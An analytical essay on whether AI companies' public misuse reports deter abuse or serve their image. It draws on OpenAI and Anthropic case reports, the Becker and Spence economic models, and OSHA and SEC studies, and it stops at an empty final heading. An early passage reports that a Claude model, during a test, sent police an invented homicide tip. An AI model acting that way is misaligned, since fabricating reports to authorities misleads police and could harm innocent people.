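# Do AI developers' public reports on misuse deter abuse or mainly serve their image?

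## What do AI developers publish when they act against misuse?

Companies that sell access to AI models set rules for their customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both forbid using their models for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents, among other things. When they catch a customer breaking the rules, they usually ban the customer's account. They later describe some of these cases in public misuse reports, which explain how customers used the models for harm and what the company did about it. OpenAI published its first misuse report in February 2024.

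Developers also publish accounts of their own systems' failures, which differ from misuse reports. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of users, one Russian and one Iranian, who had planted propaganda in news outlets. A day later, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models, during a test, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Only OpenAI's announcement is a misuse report, because it describes other people's wrongdoing and the company's part in stopping it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the Claude incident "unacceptable". A developer has much less to gain from admitting a fault in its own product than from reporting misuse it has stopped.

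### One case, from a tip to a publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the company's enforcement work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) gives enough detail to show that OpenAI followed much the same steps against a Cambodian scam ring.

The case began with a lead from staff at the messaging service WhatsApp. Developers also find suspects through their own detection software and public sources. OpenAI's investigators then reviewed the suspect accounts' requests to ChatGPT. The users had it write and translate messages to their targets, and they made fake dating profiles, forged passports and a bogus cryptocurrency trading screen. The investigators divide such scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that extracts the money. The network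 also used ChatGPT for office work, including records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the scammers may have been victims of trafficking.

OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Cambodia and that the operation probably worked in or around Poipet, a city that press reports had repeatedly linked to scam compounds. It named no person or company. It banned the accounts, passed identifying details to industry partners and the authorities, and took unspecified steps to make it harder for the same people to return. It published the case on July 31, 2026. The losses remain unknown. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, and some mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

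A tip from one developer can start an investigation at another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a tip from OpenAI about repeat offending on its own platform led Anthropic's investigators to a user producing political posts about Kenya. The user asked Claude for tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comment. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same template was also used to advertise retail brands. Anthropic never established who the user was, but it removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detection based on the pattern of behaviour to catch similar operations.

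### The reports since February 2024

OpenAI's first report covered hackers linked to governments, and Microsoft, its partner and investor, published a companion account the same day. OpenAI's second report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), followed in May. Influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, have filled much of OpenAI's reporting since. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2025), OpenAI described itself as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. By that October it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to a report of the same title by Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025).

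Until early 2026, OpenAI published a collection of cases roughly every four months. The February collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ranges from a romance scam called "Date Bait" to China's "cyber special operations". Since then, OpenAI has published shorter, more frequent reports on one or two cases each. These covered two Chinese campaigns in June, Cambodian scammers in July and a Russian front institute in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, covered Russian and Iranian propagandists. A week earlier, the company also disclosed a campaign by more than 15,000 accounts to copy the model behind ChatGPT (The News International, *ChatGPT under attack?*, 2026).

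Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. It released threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, plus a separate disclosure in February 2026 about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups the cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Unlike the others, distillation most directly harms the developer.

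Google and Microsoft had large security-research teams before they sold chatbots, and those teams publish much of the companies' work on AI misuse. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described how government-backed hackers used its Gemini model, and in 2026 the company published a tracker on hostile distillation. Microsoft's teams often see attacks from the victim's side. In July 2026 they described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic reported in September that a Russian espionage group using Claude had employed that method.

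### What an entry contains and what it omits

An OpenAI entry usually has parts headed "Actor", "Behavior" and "Impact". The first campaign in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is typical. Under "Actor", OpenAI writes that the accounts likely originated in China, used VPNs to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI does not offer service there, and probably belonged to the social media team of a private company working for provincial governments. "Behavior" covers comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills, with screenshots of the posts on X. Under "Impact", OpenAI rates the report's two campaigns together as Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution of how far an influence operation has spread. Category One means that the activity stayed on one platform and nobody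 outside the operation took it up.

Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that most operations OpenAI tracks score a one or a two. The Russian operation of October 2026 scored five, OpenAI's first at that level, and the Iranian one scored four.

Anthropic gives each actor a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Its entries describe the key findings, the stages of the operation and Claude's part in each, and then the countermeasures. In its hacking cases, Anthropic also tries to judge "uplift", its term for how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Many entries end with indicators of compromise, technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that others can search for in their own systems. For a network of fraudulent dating apps, for example, Anthropic listed web domains,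 a server address and app package names.

Both companies hedge their attributions with terms such as "likely" or "low confidence", and both admit that they see only part of an operation. Anthropic can see a propagandist write posts, but it has to rely on public sources and other platforms to learn what happened to them. OpenAI's entries on the Cambodian scammers and the Chinese campaigns omit the number of banned accounts, what the operators did afterwards, and how many other investigations the company ran but did not publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its published cases are not typical misuse and calls them the "most notable and novel" it has found.

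### The penalties

The mildest response is for the model to refuse a request, which leaves the user free to try another. ChatGPT declined to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for one of the campaigns in OpenAI's June report. Claude would not name real people as militants for a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

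A ban is the heaviest penalty a developer can impose without a court or the police. It ends the user's access but carries no fine and leaves no criminal record.

Developers can also report misuse to the authorities. They commonly share what they know with governments in hacking and fraud cases, as Anthropic did with the extortion crews it linked to a hacker collective called ShinyHunters. Threats of violence raise a harder question. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines "proactive referral", in which a company reports a private conversation to the police without being asked. The paper gives two cases. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and she was soon arrested on a charge of making written threats. In June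 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The following February the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The researchers read 27 public documents from six American companies to find out when each might make such a referral.

| Company | Grounds for disclosure in its public documents | Recipient named | Basis for the decision |
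| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Law enforcement | Review by trained staff |
| Microsoft | Crimes against the company, its employees or its customers; emergencies involving death or serious injury | Law enforcement | Good-faith belief |
| Meta | Seven situations, including risk of death, fraud prevention and protection of property | Law enforcement and government authorities, among others | Good-faith belief |
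| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Government and law enforcement, among others | Good-faith belief |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | None | Good-faith belief |
| xAI | Protection of rights and property, and of anyone's personal safety | None | Not stated |

OpenAI's policy on police referrals looks the narrowest, but Cheon and colleagues point out that this reading depends on giving its safety notice priority over a later privacy policy with broader terms. None of the six companies disclosed which specific facts decide a referral, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Someone planning to misuse a model therefore has little idea how likely the company is to report it to the police.

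Lawsuits are rarer. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service, and in February 2025 it publicly named four of the people involved.

That was unusual, because the public seldom learns who a banned user was. OpenAI gives operations nicknames, such as "Dark Clark" for the Russian one of October 2026, after a fake persona called Mia Clark. Anthropic described two members of a Chinese hacking group as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan but did not name them. Both developers name organisations more readily. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) identifies the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body in Israel that the campaign promoted, but not the people in Russia who ran the accounts. Anthropic has named a French advertising agency, a surveillance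 vendor and several Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba. Publicity may therefore harm a firm with a reputation to protect, whereas an anonymous scammer in Poipet loses only an account, as far as the report shows.

### What the companies say the reports are for

Both companies' main stated reason for publishing is to inform others. Anthropic hopes to help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. It also says it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". OpenAI writes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that misusers combine AI with websites, social media accounts and sometimes a second AI model, and that it shares what it learns so that industry and society can better identify and avoid such threats. Nimmo and colleagues also cite raising public awareness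 as an aim.

These statements at most imply deterrence. In its August 2026 report on the Russian institute, OpenAI mentions tools to "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose" covert operations, and exposure hurts an operation that depends on hiding its origin. OpenAI ends the report by remarking that even a minor use of AI can lead to the exposure of the broader operation, which a propagandist could fairly take as a warning.

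OpenAI also presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian states. Its June 2026 report described two campaigns. One attacked the building of American data centres, which OpenAI depends on to grow. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to accounts that spread false claims of a ChatGPT data breach. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they gave OpenAI political and business reasons to publish them, beyond helping outside investigators.

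Bans and reports could have several effects, whatever the companies intend. Specific deterrence occurs when a punished person offends less because of the punishment, for example if the Poipet scammers stopped using AI for fear of another ban. General deterrence occurs when other people offend less because they learn of the punishment, so it depends on publication more than the other effects on offenders do. Incapacitation prevents harm by removing the offender's means, even if the offender still wants to offend. Displacement occurs when the offender carries on with another account, model or method, and it can cancel much of what a ban achieves. Signalling occurs when a developer, by publishing, shows customers, regulators and investors what kind of company it is. It is a costly signal if an uncommitted firm would find it too expensive to copy.

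## How would one tell deterrence from image-building?

Gary Becker's economic model of crime describes how a would-be offender weighs the risk of punishment, so it helps to work out what a misuse report must change to deter anyone. Michael Spence's economic model of signalling describes how someone with a hidden quality can prove it to strangers. This helps to work out what a developer must give up for its report to reveal anything about the developer.

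### The offender's calculation

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that offenders make choices much as other people do. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility, roughly satisfaction, than the best other use of the same time and resources. Suppose that an offence brings an income Y, that the offender expects punishment with probability p, and that the punishment hurts as much as losing a sum of money f. The expected utility of the offence is then

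EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. The first term covers the chance of punishment and the second the chance of getting away with it. Y can include non-monetary rewards, and f puts fines, prison and other penalties on one scale.

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the formula reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. The expected penalty deters this person when it exceeds the gain from the offence minus the value of the best alternative. If the alternative is worth nothing, it has to exceed the whole gain.

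Someone deterred from one crime may commit another instead. In Becker's model, the number of offences a person commits depends on what they could earn from legal work and from other illegal activities, and he cited evidence that offenders switch between offences. For a scammer who uses ChatGPT, the nearest alternative may be to run the same scam with a different model.

Becker's model also includes incapacitation. A shift from fines to prison reduces offences at least for a while, because prisoners cannot commit them. An account ban has the same effect only until the user regains access.

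A low chance of a harsh penalty can carry the same expected penalty as a high chance of a mild one. For example, a 30% chance of losing $50 and a 1% chance of losing $1,500 both amount to an expected loss of $15. Catching people costs money, so governments have a reason to prefer harsh penalties that are rarely imposed. AI developers mostly can't do this because they can do little more than ban accounts. They can instead try to catch more misusers or make it harder for banned users to return.

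### Certainty and severity

The evidence on crime favours catching more people. Nagin's chapter *Deterrence*, which restates the conclusions of his 2013 review, found that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, yet David Lee and Justin McCrary found no measurable drop in offending at that age. More police on the street do reduce crime. When Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood and ahead of its severity.

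The certainty of a penalty deters people only if they dislike the penalty, though it doesn't have to be draconian. Nagin describes an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay outstanding court fines. The researchers called the result "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty.

Much of the pain of arrest also comes from outside the courts, since an arrested person may lose friends, a job or social standing however light the sentence. The arrest alone brings these losses, which may be one reason the certainty of arrest matters so much. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account opened under a false name suffers almost none of them.

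Most of this research concerns street crime and may transfer poorly to fraud. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less, presumably because street patrols had never done much to prevent it. Punishment also doesn't reliably reform offenders. Nagin and his co-authors found that prison, compared with penalties such as probation, leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it. Developers therefore need evidence before they can assume that a ban has reformed the banned user.

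### How publicity could change the calculation

The p in Becker's formula is the offender's own estimate of the risk of punishment, which may be badly wrong. *Arrested Development*, an article on deterrence theory, reports that several earlier studies found no link between the actual risk of punishment and people's beliefs about it. Even a correct belief may not change behavior. Randi Hjalmarsson, whose work Nagin reviews, found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of adult criminal responsibility. She found no convincing evidence that they then committed fewer crimes.

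Publicity might strengthen the link between actual and perceived risk. In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2014) suggested that a regulator could make enforcement seem more likely by pursuing prominent bankers or famous deals. He thought this plausible but knew of no firm theory or evidence for it. However, other researchers have measured the effects of publicity on securities fraud and workplace safety.

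A misuse report could raise or lower a potential misuser's estimate of the chance of being caught. Someone who assumed that nobody looks at chatbot conversations would learn that investigators sometimes do, but someone who imagined constant surveillance might be reassured to read that OpenAI had reported only about 40 networks in its first 20 months of publishing. If the true chance of a ban were 30%, accurate publicity would frighten a misuser who had guessed 5% and embolden one who had guessed 60%. Reports can also lower the actual chance of being caught, because misusers can learn what to avoid by reading how investigators recognised an earlier operation.

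A report can deter misuse and improve the developer's image at the same time. If it shows only successes, the company looks more vigilant than it is, and misusers who believe the report will overestimate their risk of being caught. This deterrent may stop working once enough of them share their experiences.

Publication can also change the other terms in the formula. It raises f when an operation depends on secrecy, as a propagandist's fake institute does. It lowers Y when banks, social media platforms or potential victims use the information to block the scheme. Misuse then becomes less profitable, and some people may give it up even if they don't fear being caught.

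### A scammer and a broker

Deterrence depends heavily on the size of the penalty, as some invented figures illustrate. A scammer who gains $2,000 a month from using a model faces a 30% chance of a ban each month, and replacing the account costs $50. The expected penalty is 0.30 × $50, or $15 a month. A stockbroker who cheats a client has only a 5% chance of being punished but would lose a career worth $1 million, so the expected penalty is $50,000. The developer catches a larger share of offenders than the broker's regulator does, but the expected penalty it imposes is more than 3,000 times smaller.

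Publicity can do little to deter the scammer. Even if a report convinced the scammer that a ban was certain, the expected penalty would rise only to $50, and the scam would still bring in $1,950. A report that raised the broker's estimate of the chance of being penalized by one percentage point would add $10,000 to the broker's expected penalty.

If the chance of a ban is 30%, the ban would need to cost the scammer more than $6,667 to make the scam unprofitable. Tuch similarly calculates the penalty that makes wrongdoers bear the harm they cause by dividing that harm by the chance of punishment. If the scammer's victims lose $2,000 a month, the penalty is also $6,667, more than 130 times the price of a new account.

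A ban costs the scammer $50 if they return at once. If each ban also stops their work for almost five days, they lose about $317 in income as well, which raises the cost of a ban to $367 and the expected penalty to $110. A penalty of that size may make the scammer switch, but it is still far too small to make them quit.

Suppose a rival model would bring in $1,900 a month with no risk of a ban. Staying with the first model yields $2,000 − $110, or $1,890, so the scammer moves. The first developer sees the abuse disappear from its platform and could truthfully report a success. But the scammer's takings before penalties have fallen only 5%, from $2,000 to $1,900, so if that money comes from victims, they are barely better off.

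Competition makes this problem worse over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), starts from the observation that an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it. If the rival model improved until it was worth $1,990 to the scammer, the original $15 penalty would be enough to make the scammer switch to it, and the scammer's takings would fall by only 0.5%. As rivals catch up, a developer's bans can clear its own platform more easily while preventing less harm. How often banned users actually move has to be measured, and a developer's own figures are not enough to establish it.

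### When a report is a costly signal

A report that deters nobody may still reveal something about the company that published it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how employers could identify good workers before hiring them. In its example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one 2. Both can acquire education, but each unit costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5.

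Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, and that each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 1/2. The less productive worker will not study if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive worker will study if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so y* must be below 2. At any standard between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and employers can tell them apart. If education cost both kinds of worker the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) states that signalling costs must differ sufficiently among the senders.

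Customers and regulators cannot watch an AI developer's investigations, so they cannot directly see how committed it is to preventing misuse. Suppose that a reputation for vigilance is worth $10 million a year. A committed developer already employs investigators, so a public report costs it only another $1 million. An uncommitted developer would first have to spend $15 million on a team, which is more than the reputation is worth, so it would stay silent. A published report would then be evidence of commitment. But if the uncommitted developer could find five lurid cases and write them up for $1 million, both companies would publish, and readers could not tell which one was committed.

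A voluntary promise is easy to make, so it can be weak evidence of what a company will do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined sixteen companies that had made the same safety commitments to the US government. On one of its tallies, OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, so the date of signing was of some use in predicting a company's score.

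Publishing a misuse report demands more of a developer than signing a pledge. The developer pays investigators, reveals something about how it detects abuse, and admits that criminals found its product useful. It also reminds ordinary customers that its staff may read their conversations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes this tension between openness and the need for privacy and security in a 2023 brief on AI signalling. But the developer chooses which cases to publish, and banned users are unlikely to come forward and dispute its account, which makes it easier for a developer concerned mainly with its image to produce a similar report.

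CSET's brief distinguishes several kinds of costly signal, which apply to different parts of a developer's conduct. Money spent on an investigations team is a sunk cost. A public promise to report every quarter ties the developer's hands, because stopping would be embarrassing. Giving outside inspectors access for years would be an instalment cost, which the developer bears over time. A single report on a few chosen cases involves much less of any of these.

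Reputation can also encourage honest reporting. Spence modeled job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but developers publish repeatedly, so a false report could damage the credibility of all their later ones. That risk discourages false reports only if someone can discover that they are false.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects AI companies' voluntary sharing of information with the US government to fall short as transparency becomes more expensive for them. A developer that kept publishing misuse reports then would give better evidence of its commitment than one that published while it cost little.

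A misuse report could be excellent evidence that a developer is vigilant without preventing a single scam. Similarly, education in Spence's model signals a worker's productivity, even though he assumed for simplicity that it does nothing to improve it. Image-building is not always deceptive, since a report can give a developer a good image that it deserves.

### When the punisher benefits

Punishment and reputation are hard to separate even in simple experiments with money. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied people who punish selfish behaviour that has not harmed them. Such punishment can deter selfishness and also advertise that the punisher is trustworthy. In their model, people who gain from being trustworthy anyway lose less, on balance, by punishing. A developer whose business customers would leave over abuse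 is in a similar position, because it has reasons both to stop misuse and to be seen stopping it.

Helping others may improve a reputation more than punishing wrongdoers does. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports an experiment in which people spent more on both punishing and helping when a potential partner could see them, but the increase was larger for helping. Observers also preferred helpful partners to punitive ones by a wider margin. If the same holds for companies, a developer would signal its value as a partner more clearly by giving other firms usable warnings than by announcing bans.

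Punishment can deter less when people see that the punisher profits from it. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with another. A third player could take $5 or $10 from the first. When the third player earned a bonus for punishing, the first players shared less often than when there was no punisher. In a repeated version, sharing fell in the first round with a paid punisher, before the paid punisher had punished anyone. Paid punishers punished 72% of selfish players, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers, but they also punished 23% of the players who had shared, compared with 8%.

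Alam and Rai argue that when punishers are paid, the players can no longer tell whether a punisher objects to selfishness or just wants the bonus. The harm from payment disappeared when the rules allowed punishment only for players who kept everything. By analogy, a developer that gains from its bans would do well to tie them to clear public rules. OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese campaigns covered posts opposing data centres, which OpenAI needs, so a suspicious reader could take the bans as a warning to critics rather than to covert operators.

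The comparison is limited because the participants were strangers dividing $20, with an ordinary sense of fairness to appeal to. A crime ring already knows that fraud is wrong and cares mainly about the money. The developer's motives are more likely to matter to people near the edge of the rules, such as a marketing agency wondering whether a few fake reviews are acceptable.

### Separating the explanations

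One cannot tell from the number of bans whether reports deter misuse. Bans could fall because fewer people tried to misuse the model or because more people misused it undetected. Nagin makes a similar point about the police, who deter most when a potential offender sees them and never commits the crime. Arrest figures don't include these cases because no one is arrested.

Misuse might fall after a ban simply because the banned users have lost access (incapacitation). To isolate the effect of publishing, one would compare publicised bans with similar unpublicised ones, measuring misuse among users the developer had not banned. The comparison must also account for surges in misuse, which give developers more to report. Reports and misuse could therefore rise together even if each report discouraged some people.

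Motives are also hard to infer from a single document. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that the same public signal can mean different things to different receivers. A report on a foreign propaganda network may warn the propagandists, help a social media company find their accounts and also impress legislators. Evidence that a report had one of these effects is therefore not evidence that it lacked the others.

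Some evidence can still favour one explanation over another, such as whether a company reports its failures. A company that only wants to look good has good reason to leave them out, while a committed company might publish them because a less committed rival would not.

| What to observe | If reports deter misusers | If reports inform defenders | If reports build an image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
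| Misuse after publication | Users who were never banned attempt less of it, including on rival models | Attempts may continue, but other companies stop more of them | No change that follows publication |
| Banned users | Fewer return, although they could | They return, but others recognise them sooner | They return as often as before |
| Contents | The chance and speed of detection, and what misusers lost | Indicators of compromise and methods precise enough to search for | Striking successes, with few totals or failures |
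| Timing | Regular, and soon after the bans | While the technical traces are still in use, often privately before publication | When regulators, investors or customers are paying attention |
| Response of the audience | Misusers discuss the risk and abandon plans | Security teams block the listed addresses and find related cases | Officials and customers think better of the developer |
| If publishing stops earning praise | The developer continues as long as misusers take notice | The developer continues to share, perhaps only in private | The developer publishes less |

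## Do publicised SEC cases and workplace-safety violations deter other firms?

Publicity about one firm's violations can deter other firms. The best evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a US agency that inspects workplaces and fines employers for hazards. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an employer's penalties passed $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Matthew Johnson estimated in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that a single press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

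Most other research on the question concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC case usually brings fines, lawsuits and bad publicity together, so researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the publicity.

### Employers on either side of the cutoff

Employers fined $39,000 and $41,000 are much more alike than employers fined $10,000 and $90,000, and a slightly stricter inspector could have moved one of them across OSHA's cutoff for press releases. They pay almost the same penalty, but the employer fined $41,000 is much more likely to appear in a press release. Comparing the employers fined $10,000 and $90,000 would reveal little about the effect of press releases, because the second probably runs a more dangerous workplace. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers did not know to bargain for a fine just below it. In an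 earlier draft of the study, Johnson (2017) confirmed that fines did not bunch on either side of the cutoff.

OSHA sent the press releases, which described the violations and the fines, to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day. Managers of similar workplaces nearby were therefore the most likely to hear about a case.

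Johnson looked for general deterrence among these neighbours. The study's appendix covers 9,761 inspections of workplaces within 5 kilometres of an employer in the same sector that had been fined an amount near the cutoff. All took place in the three years after the fine. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit around employers fined just above the cutoff than around those fined just below it.

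That figure understates the effect of a press release because OSHA's offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If those additional press releases account for the whole difference, each one reduced violations per inspection by 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7. That is a 73% drop from the average of 2.3 without a press release. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations, so the true drop could be as small as a fifth.

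The effect was weaker over larger areas:

| Same-sector workplaces within | Fewer violations per inspection after a press release | Fall relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The improvement appeared within six months and persisted into the third year. In the draft, Johnson also found no improvement in other sectors at any distance, and no effect at cutoffs that OSHA did not use. Before 2009, two regions already had a $40,000 cutoff, and crossing it reduced nearby violations there but not elsewhere in the country, so something else about a $40,000 fine is unlikely to explain the result. Serious accidents seem to have fallen too, since inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations were 47% less common around employers just above the cutoff.

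Inspectors see violations only at the workplaces they visit, and accidents and complaints prompt many of the visits. If press releases prevented accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, inspectors would visit fewer of them, and conditions would look better than they were. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis with inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Fines at neighbouring workplaces fell by a similar amount, although the result was less certain.

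The figure of 210 inspections depends on how widely one counts the benefits. Earlier research cited in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. A press release therefore improved each workplace within 5 kilometres about one and a half times as much as inspecting it would have. The 2017 draft counted only those nearby workplaces, which received about 20 inspections on average, and put the figure at 40 or more. The published figure adds up smaller improvements at many more workplaces. Johnson told *Safety+Health* that it involved some assumptions and mentioned about 311 inspections within 31 miles.

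Inspections are also a weak deterrent to compare publicity with. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016, and the law limits OSHA's fines. An employer who expects neither another visit nor a large fine has little reason to fear inspectors, so bad publicity may easily matter more. Johnson left open whether publicity would compare as well with frequent inspections backed by heavy fines.

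### Pressure from workers

Where union workplaces were more common, a press release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres, but it had no measurable effect where they were relatively rare. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which let workers decline to pay union dues and so tend to weaken unions.

The likely explanation is that workers use news of violations to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and employers make improvements before their own workers do the same. Employers without a union may also make improvements, to give their workers less reason to form one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because states with right-to-work laws often have other policies that favour employers. But it suggests that publicity deters firms only when the people it reaches have the power to act on it.

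Managers may instead have learned from the press releases that OSHA was more active than they had thought. Johnson looked for signs of this in the kinds of violation that declined. Around employers just above the cutoff, violations of the rules that the fined employer had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, as did violations of all other rules, so managers were not just fixing the faults that OSHA had publicised. However, violations of the publicised rules were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25%, compared with 15% for the others. Some managers may well therefore have been learning what inspectors look for.

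Workplaces named in a press release also seemed to improve, although they already knew about OSHA's inspections and fines. Those just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below. This evidence of specific deterrence is weaker, because it rests on only 468 inspections and the difference is no longer statistically significant when inspections prompted by accidents, complaints and referrals are excluded.

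Misuse reports that hide the offender's identity can deter abuse only by informing readers about the risk of getting caught. They don't threaten anyone's reputation, whereas employers probably responded to OSHA mainly because they feared losing their standing with workers.

### SEC cases and other firms' accounts

Several studies have found that firms behave better after SEC enforcement, but these studies are less able to isolate the effect of publicity. In *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal studied the industry peers of firms accused of misconduct by the SEC or by their own investors. They measured discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, such as estimates of how many customers will fail to pay. Managers can use these estimates to make a bad year look good.

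*Study Finds Class Actions Deter Financial Wrongdoing*, by the law firm Stoll Berne, describes a study whose sample included 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class-action lawsuits. Afterwards, the average peer firm cut its discretionary accruals by an amount equal to 14% to 22% of its usual return on assets. For a firm that normally earns 5% on its assets, that is roughly 0.7% to 1.1% of assets. Isolated enforcement actions in an industry had no effect. Cases against more visible firms deterred peers more only when those firms faced both an SEC action and a lawsuit, which suggests that visibility adds little without a heavy penalty.

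The timing of enforcement makes these results harder to interpret. *Enforcement Waves and Spillovers* (Choi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,286 federal actions for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2015. A quarter of them came in waves that hit one industry at a time, usually after a cluster of violations. The SEC therefore tends to act when an industry's accounting has been unusually aggressive, and some firms might have become more cautious even without enforcement.

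Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, used distance from the SEC's offices as a measure of how much firms knew about its work, because nearby managers are more likely to meet SEC staff or hire former staff. They studied 331 firms that had to lower the past earnings they had reported because of accounting irregularities between 1997 and 2002. Counties more than 100 kilometres from an SEC office were three and a half times as likely as closer counties to have such a correction.

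But the SEC was also more likely to investigate firms near its offices, so managers there faced a greater risk of getting caught, however much they knew. (*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* mentions SEC lawyers' career interests as another influence on which cases the agency takes.) Kedia and Rajgopal also found fewer corrections in counties with more past SEC cases. Local firms may have learned from those cases (general deterrence), or the SEC may have already dealt with the worst offenders (incapacitation). The researchers did not have the data to distinguish between these explanations.

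### How long the effect lasts

Regulation Fair Disclosure, an SEC rule, aims to stop insiders from passing company news to favoured investors before the public hears it. In *Short memories?*, Ghoshal, Bengtzen and Roberts tested whether enforcement of the rule changed insiders' behaviour. They could not observe the tips, so they looked for signs of informed trading before S&P 500 companies announced their earnings between 1995 and 2015.

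Leakage fell immediately after the SEC took action, and it fell more when the action followed a long period of inactivity. *How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the drop was especially large when the SEC used a stronger measure than it ever had before. This happened when it proposed the rule in 1999, first fined an individual insider in 2003, and first made an insider pay from personal funds in 2010. These escalations changed behaviour for about 24 months.

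Three events are little evidence for estimating how long people remember. The first was a new rule, with no offender to punish, and the other two both drew attention and made the penalty harsher. The study shows that deterrence fades without fresh action, but it cannot show how long publicity would work if penalties stayed the same.

### Reputational losses and fines

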